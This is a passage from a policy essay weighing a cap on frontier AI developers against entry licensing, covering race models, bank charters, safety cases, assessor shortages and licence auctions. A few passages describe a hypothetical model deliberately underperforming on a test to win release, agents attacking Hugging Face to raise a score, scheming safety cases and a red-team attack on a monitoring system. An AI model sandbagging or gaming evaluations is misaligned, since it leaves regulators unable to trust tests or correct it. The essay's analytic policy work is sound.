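Holding back is a smaller worry for frontier AI than for ordinary products, because waiting for a rival's mistake is useful only if everyone survives it. The problem is also defined by what is best for the two companies, not for society. When the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best if neither releases early. They recommend making companies pay for more of the harm and regulating releases directly where that isn't enough.

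*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two competing companies would stop advancing AI on their own. Suppose each month of progress would raise a company's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still. When the risk of disaster from another month of progress reaches 3 percent, continuing is worthwhile only if the rival continues too. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, either can stop at that point, knowing the other will follow. They may stop sooner, but neither will continue past that point.

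The reasoning also works with more companies. Each one that stops knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last company left will prefer to stop too. So companies may still stop even when there are many of them, although a monopolist might stop earlier than any group of competitors.

The agreement becomes fragile when news that one company has stopped is slow to reach the other, because each then prefers to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the news is slow enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A company that thinks its rival might never stop also has little reason to stop. Faster news usually helps, but it can briefly make things worse because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

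Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' capabilities increased the danger. In their model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond later, so learning that a rival is close behind only leads them to choose less of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, companies learn whether a rival has stopped and can stop in return. An inspector who reports that a company has paused is therefore more useful than one who reports how good its newest model is.

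A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the best model is more capable than safety research can handle. If the risk beyond that point is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster and companies are more patient. It is harder when companies can hide their models, because one can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Musk's idea of pacing only what the public sees would leave more models hidden.

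In the intermediate case, the same two companies could be reckless or careful. A cap would not determine which, but credible inspections or a common rule might.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a case where competition improves safety. One AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice and damage the agencies' reputations. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximize the group's total profit. The AI provider may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

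Companies win customers from rivals by moving faster in Gan's model and by being safer in Tsoy's. The models differ because customers and agencies are affected by a chatbot's mistakes soon after they happen, while nobody can switch to a safer company after a global catastrophe. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the competing firms in his model mostly buy AI rather than develop frontier models. His result is a reason to keep many companies selling AI products, which a cap on training might allow, but it doesn't show how many companies should train the underlying models.

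### Experiments with people and language models

Researchers have also asked people to play an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, who reproduced the game with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), describe its rules. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at a random time, and the player in front wins a prize of 100.

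The winner may then lose all its earnings. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that was unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The loser keeps what it earned during the race.

The researchers compared the two higher levels of risk, as planned, and found no clear difference in how people played. In a later, unplanned analysis, they found that people's unsafe choices were linked to the rival's last move, to whether they were ahead or behind, and to their own first move. A new experiment is needed to confirm these links. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third would have made people more reckless. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them, whereas an AI catastrophe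 would harm the loser and the public too.

Pham and colleagues ran races with two to five language models and found that unsafe choices did not become steadily more common as the number of players grew. The pattern for three to five players depended on which language model was playing. This is only weak evidence against the claim that more competitors always encourage recklessness, because some of the models could repeat the rules without keeping track of the race or calculating their expected winnings, and rewording the same game could change their choices. The payoff rule also changed when more than two players took part, so differences between groups might not come from the number of rivals alone. Neither experiment is much help to a legislator choosing between three developers and six.

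### Would protected profits make developers careful?

A different argument for a cap comes from banking. The more a company's license is worth, the more it has to lose from an accident that could get the license revoked. Suppose a developer called Juniper can take a shortcut that has a 90 percent chance of earning it an extra $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that ends its business. The expected gain is $9 billion. If Juniper's license is worth $200 billion because few competitors are allowed, the expected loss is $20 billion and Juniper refuses. If more competitors are licensed and the license is worth only $50 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion and Juniper takes the shortcut.

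The economist Michael Keeley (1990) tested this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. American laws had long limited competition between banks, which made a bank's charter, its permission to operate, valuable. With deposit insurance, most customers didn't need to worry about how risky their bank was, so the fear of losing its charter was an important reason for a bank to be careful. Keeley argued that growing competition had made charters less valuable and so encouraged banks to take more risks.

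He found that banks with more market power, measured by the market value of their assets relative to book value, held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so depositors with their own money at risk seemed to think these banks were safer.

The evidence from banking concerns real companies, unlike the game-theory models, but economists have disputed whether less competition makes banks safer. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that banks with little competition charge higher interest on loans, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects. A bank can then become less safe even if its managers are cautious.

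Gan's model helps show when the argument might apply to AI. A cap could increase B, the business that every licensed developer keeps, or Π, the extra prize for the winner. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe is about 49 percent if the prize is as large as the basic business, 75 percent if it is three times as large, and 81 percent if it is nine times as large. So steady profits shared among three companies would encourage caution, while a contest in which one company takes nearly everything would discourage it. To get the banking effect, legislators would have to protect the losers' profits as well as limit the number of competitors.

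The threat of losing a license also works best against accidents that a regulator would notice and survive, such as the hack of Hugging Face. A company whose AI kills most people loses everything with or without a license, so a more valuable license gives it little extra reason to prevent that unless the business itself is also worth more. Keeley's evidence therefore supports a cap more as a way to prevent ordinary recklessness than as protection against extinction. This could still be a considerable benefit, since ordinary recklessness might lead to something worse.

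### What the models leave out

These models don't include the theft of AI weights, so the probabilities above leave out any security advantage of having fewer developers. None of the calculations covers a cap that binds American developers but not their Chinese competitors. The models also leave out most of what happens inside a company, including competition between its teams.

The models of racing leave out most of the effects on people who don't own AI companies. Gan's common rule maximizes the developers' own expected value. It doesn't count the benefits that customers lose by waiting, which would favor faster development, or the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favor slower development. The models also leave out the danger of concentrated power.

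Perhaps the most important omission for choosing between a cap and an entry standard is the official's decision about which developers stay. Teams may differ in ability or in how far ahead they are, but the private companies all start with the same standard of care, which real companies might not. Suppose four developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, more careless one has a 20 percent chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 26 percent. If a cap of three removes two of the careful developers, it falls only to about 23 percent. If an inspector excludes only the careless one, four developers remain and it falls to about 8 percent.

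## Can a safety standard be written, checked and kept strict?

A supporter of a cap can agree that companies' conduct matters more than their number, and still reject an entry standard because nobody knows how to test for safety. The Institute for Security and Technology comes close to this view in its line-by-line reading of OpenAI's blueprint. It finds no agreed way to measure how likely developers are to lose control of a model, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Even tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons have no agreed method. Under the blueprint, the government's testing body would develop the methods later, with help from the companies it would assess.

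How serious this problem is depends on what the law requires an applicant to prove. Juniper, the imaginary newcomer, might have to show that thieves can't copy its model weights, that its model lacks certain dangerous abilities, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Officials could check the security of the weights fairly well, but they could hardly check whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

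### Security of the weights

Inspectors know roughly how to check a developer's security, because banks and weapons laboratories also have to keep thieves out. They can look at who has access to the servers, read the logs and hire a team to try to break in. A successful break-in gives officials a clear reason to refuse the license and shows the developer what to fix, though a foreign state might still succeed where the team failed. RAND's five security levels already provide a scale, so a law could name the level that a frontier developer must reach.

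Inspectors seem to lack practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a real inspection so far, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Attacking a monitoring system is similar enough to attacking the defenses around model weights to suggest that outsiders could do both, but the paper mentions weight security only as something later assessments might cover.

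The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to explain in their safety plans how they protect their model weights. But the yearly audit would check only whether a company followed its own plan, so a company that promised little could pass easily unless officials used their power under the bill to set strict minimum requirements for the plans.

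### Tests for dangerous abilities

Outside evaluators have much more experience testing what models can do. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually work through an API, which lets software send a model questions and receive its answers.

These tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If Juniper's model fails to help a volunteer plan a virus, the model may be incapable of it, or the volunteer may have asked badly. A new tool might also give it the ability six months later. A standard can account for this by requiring a margin. In an example from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools. If the model improves by more than that, the old approval no longer counts.

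A margin doesn't help if the model recognizes the test. Suppose Juniper's model is very good at breaking into hospital computers, but it notices that the hospital in the test is simulated and works out that a high score would block its release. It could answer badly on purpose, and the regulator would license it. A model aiming for a high score can also spoil a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

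Google DeepMind's analysis of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows why this is hard to fix with more tests of the same kind. DeepMind argued that a model secretly working against its developer could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. But a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying, and a model with both abilities would be the best at hiding them. This hardly matters for a model far too weak to deceive anyone, but a low score becomes weaker evidence as models improve.

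For other evidence, evaluators can test copies of a model saved at different points in training, since a sudden fall in ability near the end would look suspicious. They can also study the model's ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. Both require much more access than an API gives.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had some of that access when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. But Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation was useful for understanding the attack, but a regulator could not safely have based a license on it.

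### Safety cases

No single test can show that a model is safe, so a regulator could ask Juniper for a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the AI Futures Project would base its standard on. Buhl and colleagues explain that safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly followed design rules, which critics thought gave companies little reason to look for dangers that the rules didn't mention.

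A safety case has four parts. The *scope* identifies the system and who will use it, and the *objectives* set how safe the system has to be. The *arguments* explain why it meets the objectives, and the *evidence* supports the arguments. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A safety case suits an entry standard because officials don't have to choose the tests in advance, and Juniper can use whatever evidence fits its model.

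The weakness of safety cases is that a well-written one can fool a reviewer. Buhl and colleagues note that even in older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. There is even less evidence for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for alignment and finds that none of it had been formally peer reviewed.

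DeepMind's analysis of Gemini was a safety case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of it by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's work. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but they also found many problems.

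A good law could prevent many of these problems. DeepMind never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to invent a definition. A law can include one, as the FRONTIER Act does for catastrophic risk. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Applicants could be required to specify both on a form. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything, and a licensing law would settle that.

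A law could not have ensured that DeepMind's safety argument was sound. DeepMind assumed that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and concluded that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers replied with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software change. That example is weaker because the loss falls short of the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both failures were accidents, but a malicious update could have spread through the same channel, and sending it would not have required exceptional stealth. An official working from a checklist would probably have missed this objection.

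The reviewers also pointed out that situational awareness makes AI products more useful, so developers are working to add it. The argument that Gemini was safe relied on Gemini lacking this ability. A license based on such an argument would have to expire soon, or lapse when a model passed a stated level of ability.

### Can anyone measure 1 percent?

Some proposals need precise risk estimates as well as a convincing argument. For example, if each company's risk limit tightens as more companies enter, assessors must be able to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.5 percent risk.

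An assessor can check a limit on ordinary failures by running trials. If a system gets through about 300 independent trials without failing, she can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. For a limit of half a percent, she needs about 600. She can't test for catastrophes this way, because each trial would risk causing one. Buhl and colleagues' example uses an even stricter limit, a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system kills 1,000 people or more. Showing this from operating experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event.

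Engineers can estimate very small risks by combining the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. A language model has no such parts, so any estimate of catastrophic risk is mostly expert judgment, and two honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. The FRONTIER Act has the same difficulty because it weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. If a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model passes at a yearly risk of 0.4 percent and fails at 0.6 percent.

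Supporters of a cap are right about this part of the test. An entry standard could still rely on conditions officials can measure, such as a security level, a list of forbidden abilities or a minimum share of computing power reserved for safety. The computing rule is the easiest of these to check, but in Gan's model developers responded to such a rule by racing harder with their remaining computing power.

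### How a weak minimum can lower safety

If officials can't check a strict standard, they may settle for a weak one. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how a weak standard might do harm.

Their model has two firms. A *generalist* builds a general-purpose AI model, as OpenAI does. A *specialist* then adapts it for one use, such as answering hospital patients' questions. The generalist raises the product's safety from zero to some level, and the specialist can raise it further. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms share. A firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

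In the simplest version, a product with a safety level of 0.5 earns 0.5. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the generalist adds 0.25, because beyond that point its costs rise faster than its share of the revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, which brings the safety level to 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of about 0.19.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway. The specialist spends 0.16 to do all the safety work and takes in 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The generalist spends nothing and makes 0.2, more than its old profit of 0.19. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

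| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.3 is too low to matter, because the generalist would earn only 0.15 by doing nothing. Harm comes from a minimum just below the level the firms would have reached by themselves. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some minimum of this kind lowers safety whenever both firms get a share of the revenue.

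In the last row, the regulator sets a minimum for both firms. Safety doubles, and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. Each firm would do more if it were sure the other would too, but without a rule neither can trust the other's promise.

This objection to an entry standard is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Frontier developers are the generalists, and an entry standard sets a minimum for them. In the table, safety falls when the law regulates only the businesses that use their models. The paper therefore gives some support to ControlAI's plan to license both training and applications. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which may be true of hospital chatbots but is less likely when the danger is a catastrophe that mostly harms other people. And its economic model has just one generalist, so it leaves out racing between developers.

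### Three assessors and ten developers

A strict, well-written standard can still fail if too few people are available to apply it. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues named the capacity to review safety cases as an unsolved problem. Reviewers are hard to add quickly because people who understand frontier models can also work for the companies that build them, and assessors are supposed to be independent of those companies.

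Suppose a law bars companies from training a frontier model until an assessor has approved their safety case. There are three assessors, each review takes nine months, and ten developers apply on the same day. Juniper is last in line. Like the small company in the earlier example, it spends $25 million a month while it waits.

| Place in the queue | Decision arrives after | Cost of waiting at $25 million a month |
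|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 9 months | $225 million |
| 4th to 6th | 18 months | $450 million |
| 7th to 9th | 27 months | $675 million |
| 10th | 36 months | $900 million |

Juniper waits three years, by which time the model it planned to train is obsolete. Even after the first rush, three assessors together can finish only four reviews a year. If every developer needs one review a year for its next model, the standard in effect caps the number of developers at four, and whoever sets the order of the queue chooses which developers get those places.

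Eight assessors could review all ten developers every year, and so could three if they finished each review in about three and a half months. The second option is cheaper and faster, so politicians and applicants would probably push for it. The assessors would then have less time to find an objection like the CrowdStrike one.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this queue by letting companies train without waiting for an assessment. Very large developers must hire an assessor, but no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first assessor "with capacity to accept an engagement", so they don't break the law if no assessor is available. Assessors may hire specialists for parts of a job, so a small firm can take on work it couldn't do alone. The government's auditors would report to Congress every year on how many assessors there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out.

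Developers might still be unable to comply with the bill if there were too few assessors. Suppose the government licenses one firm, which has time for a single client, and five developers are large enough to need an assessor. A year later the duty applies to all five, and four of them can't find anyone to hire. Each could be fined up to $1 million a day, and a court might order them to comply anyway. The section on assessments makes no exception for a shortage. Officials would presumably hold back from enforcing the duty, or license weaker assessors.

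### Keeping the standard strict

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and hire their own assessors. A company can pick a lenient assessor, and an assessor that needs clients has a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill requires assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, lets officials order an extra assessment at any time to check an assessor's findings, and takes away the license of any assessor whose methods become obsolete. These rules would probably catch a plainly dishonest assessor. They would work less well against one that was slightly too lenient with everyone, because nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to prove the leniency.

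The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach. But if falling costs let developers build dangerous models that fall below the thresholds, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, only Congress could lower them.

Officials could respond faster to changes in the technology if they were free to rewrite the conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such officials are always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which will usually be a frontier developer. It proposes that they consult the public and give reasons for each change. That would slow them down, which may matter when a new model appears every few months.

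### Would a cap need the same tests?

A cap doesn't remove the need for any of this. Officials with three places to fill still have to find out which applicants are careless, and the three winners will go on to train new models, each of which might be dangerous. If no safety test works, officials can't know that the chosen three are safe either. The argument that safety can't be tested therefore supports a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, rather than a cap.

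Supporters of a cap can answer that three companies are easier to examine closely than fifteen. Suppose again that 30 experienced evaluators are divided among the companies, and that each company has a 20 percent chance of hiding a serious fault. Ten evaluators per company find such a fault 90 percent of the time, while two per company find it half the time.

| Companies | Evaluators at each | Faults that evaluators miss, on average |
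|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 10 (150 in all) | 0.3 |

With 30 evaluators, the country misses 25 times as many faults at fifteen companies as it does at three. Training another 120 evaluators would reduce that to five times as many. The remaining gap doesn't depend on how hard inspection is, because it comes from having more companies where something can go wrong, as in the urn argument.

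The inspection argument for a cap depends on how quickly new evaluators can be trained. If money is the only obstacle, the law can require each applicant to pay for its own inspection team, and fifteen companies can be inspected as closely as three. If experienced evaluators will be scarce for years, a temporary cap that rises as more become available makes more sense.

Having few companies can also make officials less willing to act on what inspectors find. Suspending one of three companies would remove a third of the industry, and perhaps the army's preferred supplier, so officials would have a strong reason to accept a doubtful safety case. That reason would be weaker with fifteen companies, because fourteen would remain.

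In late 2026 evaluators are scarce enough to cause problems under either a cap or licensing. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment inside every frontier developer, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Of the two embedded assessments they describe, one lasted three weeks and the other six days. Even with a cap of three developers, following their recommendation would take far more inspection than anyone has yet carried out.

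## How a fixed number of licenses could be given out

If Congress capped the number of frontier developers at three, it would have to choose which three, a choice it would not face under an entry standard. All five of today's American developers would want a place, and so would newcomers such as Juniper, the imaginary company from earlier sections. A place could be worth a lot of money because it brings *rent*, the extra profit a firm earns when a rule keeps others out of its market.

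Governments have long had to choose who gets a limited number of radio licenses, since two stations in the same area can't use the same frequency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American airwaves, has tried most of the possible ways to choose.

### Five methods and what they select for

*Grandfathering* gives the licenses to companies already in the business. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) reports that American law did this for digital television by exempting existing broadcasters' licenses from the usual auctions. For AI it would be quick, and with a cap of five or more no company would have to close. But grandfathering selects companies for arriving early, and it gives them the rent for free. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls an AI license a "vehicle for incumbent enrichment", a criticism that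 applies more to grandfathering than to any other method.

Grandfathering also needs a qualifying date. If Congress announced in January that every company with a frontier model by December would get a place, companies would rush to finish one in time. A date already in the past avoids this. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) similarly proposes giving companies free allowances for the computation they use to run their models, based on their existing use. It would be unfair, on this view, to give OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, no more than a small company such as Harvey AI. If training allowances were given out in a similar way, the companies that had trained the most would get the most.

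In a *comparative hearing*, officials read competing applications and pick the best. The FCC relied on hearings before 1982. The economist Paul Milgrom, quoted in Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data*, describes lawyers and lobbyists arguing that their clients most deserved "a valuable but free government license." Hearings are the only one of the five methods that could reward a company for being safer than a minimum standard requires. But because officials choose the best application, a careless company could win by hiring good writers.

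They can also waste a lot of money. Suppose three places are worth $60 billion each and ten equally good companies apply. Each has a 30 percent chance of winning, so it could justify spending up to $18 billion on its application. Together the ten might spend $180 billion, the full value of the places. The public would benefit if the money went into real safety work, but Kwerel and Strack found that FCC applicants spent mainly on lawyers and engineers who prepared applications, litigated and lobbied.

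A president who disliked one company could also press officials to mark down its application. The AI Futures Project warns of a similar danger in *How to pace the US frontier*. It says the outside risk assessments it proposes are more open to government malice than a limit on computing power that binds every company equally. The next section covers the legal duties that restrain officials who choose among applicants.

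A *lottery* picks winners at random, so its results depend on who may enter. In 1982 Congress let the FCC draw lots for some licenses, and the agency dismissed unqualified applicants before the draw, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum*. An AI lottery could likewise admit only companies that had met an entry standard. If assessors can't tell a 1 percent risk from half a percent, they don't know enough to rank the companies that pass, which is a good argument for choosing among them at random. Lobbying also can't affect the outcome of a random draw.

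But a lottery for free licenses worth billions also attracts people with no plan to use them. eWeek's *A Carriers New Route* describes a man who read about the FCC's lottery in a magazine, entered twice and never won. A rich company could enter through ten subsidiaries unless the rules prohibited it. The government would also have to hold the draw before the losers had spent billions of dollars on data centers.

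Giving out licenses *first come, first served* favors applicants who move quickly and learn the rules before others do. India gave out mobile phone licenses this way in January 2008. Deccan Herald reported that the country's Supreme Court later found officials had stage-managed the process to favor companies with advance knowledge of a rule change. In 2012 the court revoked 122 licenses held by eight operators, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Revoked Licenses Are the Latest Fallout from India's 2G Telecom Scam*. Supreme Court Observer's *Reserve Price For 2G Spectrum Licences* (2026) shows that the court was still ruling in 2026 on how much one of those operators owed.

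Giving licenses to the first companies that qualify would directly reward racing in frontier AI. It would also be the default if a legislature capped the number of licenses without choosing a method. If the cap were ten and there were already five developers, the next five companies to qualify would get licenses and the eleventh would not. This does little harm while plenty of licenses remain. According to Hazlett (1995), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, priority for the first user was the efficient rule in American radio's early years, which ended in 1927. The trouble would start when two companies were both close to qualifying for the last license.

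An *auction* sells the licenses to the highest bidders. The FCC held its first spectrum auction in 1994, and by early 2001 it had raised more than $32 billion from 32 auctions. Kwerel and Strack, who worked at the agency, argue that auctions are fast, use objective criteria and raise public money from what bidders would otherwise spend on lawyers. These advantages would carry over to AI. But their main argument is that the company willing to pay the most for a frequency will usually make the best use of it, which is much harder to believe about a license to train dangerous models.

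### Two places and four bidders

Suppose the government sells two licenses and four companies each want one. Each company knows how much profit a license would bring before safety costs and how much it plans to spend on safety. The most it can bid without losing money is the difference between the two. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Value of a place | Planned safety spending | Highest bid | Highest bid if everyone must spend 40 |
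|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Alder | 95 | 10 | 85 | 55 |
| Birch | 90 | 15 | 75 | 50 |
| Cedar | 80 | 10 | 70 | 40 |

The two highest bidders each win a license and pay the highest losing bid. A company gains nothing by bidding less than it is willing to pay, because its own bid doesn't set the price it pays. A lower bid could only make it lose a license it wanted.

Alder and Birch win and pay 70 each. Juniper comes last, although it values a place more than anyone else and would have been the most careful developer. It loses because safety spending reduces the profit from a place, and an auction selects for expected profit.

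If the law requires every developer to spend at least 40 on safety, Juniper's bid stays at 60 and the others fall. Juniper and Alder win, and the price drops to 50. The government collects 100 instead of 140, while the winners' safety spending rises from 25 to 80.

A weaker requirement might not help Juniper. If the law required only 20, Alder could still bid 75 and Birch 70, and Juniper would lose again. Juniper wins a place only if the requirement exceeds 30. A government that wants to auction places therefore has to set a strict standard first. Radio licensing works in the same order, since rules against interference apply however the FCC assigns a frequency. Kwerel and Strack leave those rules out of their comparison for that reason.

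The example assumes above all that officials can observe safety spending. If they can't, Alder could promise 40, spend 10 and still bid 85, and Birch and Cedar could do the same. The result would be the same as in the first auction, with Juniper last, but officials would believe they had licensed two careful companies. The example also assumes that a billion dollars of safety spending is equally useful in every company, though one might spend it on research and another might just relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. An auction works only as well as officials can check what companies promise, and the previous section found that they can check some conditions, such as the security of model weights, much better than others.

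Even an honest bid leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would cause, because each company counts only its own losses, as in Gan's model of the race. In the first auction, Alder outbid Juniper by 25. If Alder's thinner precautions made a $10 trillion catastrophe 0.3 percentage points more likely, the added expected harm would be $30 billion. That is more than the gap between their bids, but Alder's bid would reflect hardly any of it.

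The example also ignores the possibility that a company might pay extra to stop a particular competitor from getting a place, or that two companies might secretly agree to bid low. It also assumes that every bidder can borrow as much as a place is worth. Kwerel and Strack defend that assumption for radio, where small businesses had won licenses in 22 of 27 auctions outside broadcasting. But the trade magazine eWeek described one small company that dropped out because it had $20 million to spend on a market where bidding reached almost $40 million. Investors would probably be even more cautious about lending to a newcomer that had never trained a frontier model.

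### What happens after the winners pay

Kwerel and Strack argue that paying for a radio license doesn't lead a company to charge customers more. A landlord who inherited a building charges the same rent as one who bought an identical building next door, because both charge what tenants will pay. In the same way, a company that paid 50 for its license has no more power to raise prices than one that got it free. People also commonly worry that companies would recover the price by cutting safety, which this argument doesn't address.

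They assume that the government makes as much spectrum available as it can. A developer cap deliberately restricts the number of licenses, so AI prices might well rise. But the cap would cause that increase, and the auction would only move some of the resulting profit from the companies to the Treasury.

By the same reasoning, a winner shouldn't cut safety just because it paid a high price, since the money is gone whatever it does next. But if Alder borrowed the money and then earned less than it expected, its shareholders might have little left to lose. A risky shortcut would look attractive to them, because they would keep the gains while lenders bore much of the loss. This would undo the benefit that Keeley's work on banks suggests, which is that owners of a valuable license take care not to lose it.

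Selling licenses on credit can go badly, as it did with radio. Silicon Flatirons (2018), a technology policy center in Colorado, describes how NextWave won $4.7 billion of radio licenses and then missed its payments. The FCC repossessed the licenses and resold them, but the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law protected NextWave. After almost ten years of litigation, the company returned some licenses in exchange for $5 billion and sold others to Verizon for $3 billion. An AI law should therefore require full payment before training starts, or charge a yearly fee. It should also state what happens to the license and the model weights if the holder goes bankrupt.

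### Scoring safety as well as price

Officials could count safety spending as part of each bid instead of requiring a fixed amount. In a *scored auction*, each company offers cash and a safety commitment, and officials combine the two into a score. The table uses the companies' original plans.

| Company | Cash bid | Safety spending | Score if safety counts half as much as cash | Score if safety counts the same as cash |
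|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 60 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Alder | 85 | 10 | 90 | 95 |
| Birch | 75 | 15 | 82.5 | 90 |
| Cedar | 70 | 10 | 75 | 80 |

If safety spending counts half as much as cash, Juniper still loses. If the two count equally, Juniper wins with the top score. Each winner could then pay just enough cash to match the best losing score of 90, so Juniper would pay 50 and Alder 80. Juniper would pay 30 less than Alder because it spends 30 more on safety.

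Alder still wins with only 10 of safety spending, because cash makes up for the low spending. If some level of carelessness is unacceptable at any price, the auction needs a minimum standard as well as a score.

Companies would also change their plans to suit the formula. If a dollar of safety spending counts half as much as a dollar of cash, a company can raise its score by moving a billion dollars from safety to cash. If it counts for more, every company would promise more and more safety spending, favoring whatever kind earned the most points per dollar. Officials would have to limit the points available and spend years after the sale checking that companies kept their promises.

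*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which companies bid only with the safety of their models. Each company spends money to make its model comply with the rules and submits it to a regulator. The regulator rejects models below a threshold and allows the rest to be sold. It also pairs the allowed models at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the safer model in each pair. In the paper's experiments, compliance was 20 percent higher and participation 15 percent higher than under simpler rules.

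This design doesn't limit how many models can pass, so it is an entry standard with a prize attached. A legislator could turn it into a cap by giving the places to the companies with the safest models. Everything the companies spent competing for a place would then go into safety, including what the losers spent, which might be useful if they published what they learned. But the design assumes the regulator can measure compliance as a single number, using the same kind of test data as the companies. That is plausible for a chatbot's rate of offensive answers, but much less so for the chance that a model escapes its developer's control.

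The FCC has also taken bidders' size into account. In one auction, it gave "very small" companies a 25 percent discount. According to eWeek, two of the companies that qualified, Alaska Native and Salmon PCS, were backed by AT&T Wireless and Cingular, and AT&T planned to use some of the frequencies that Alaska Native won. If AI newcomers got a similar discount, an incumbent might finance one in return for access to its models. Regulators would have to check who paid for the bid and who would control the model.

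### How long a place lasts

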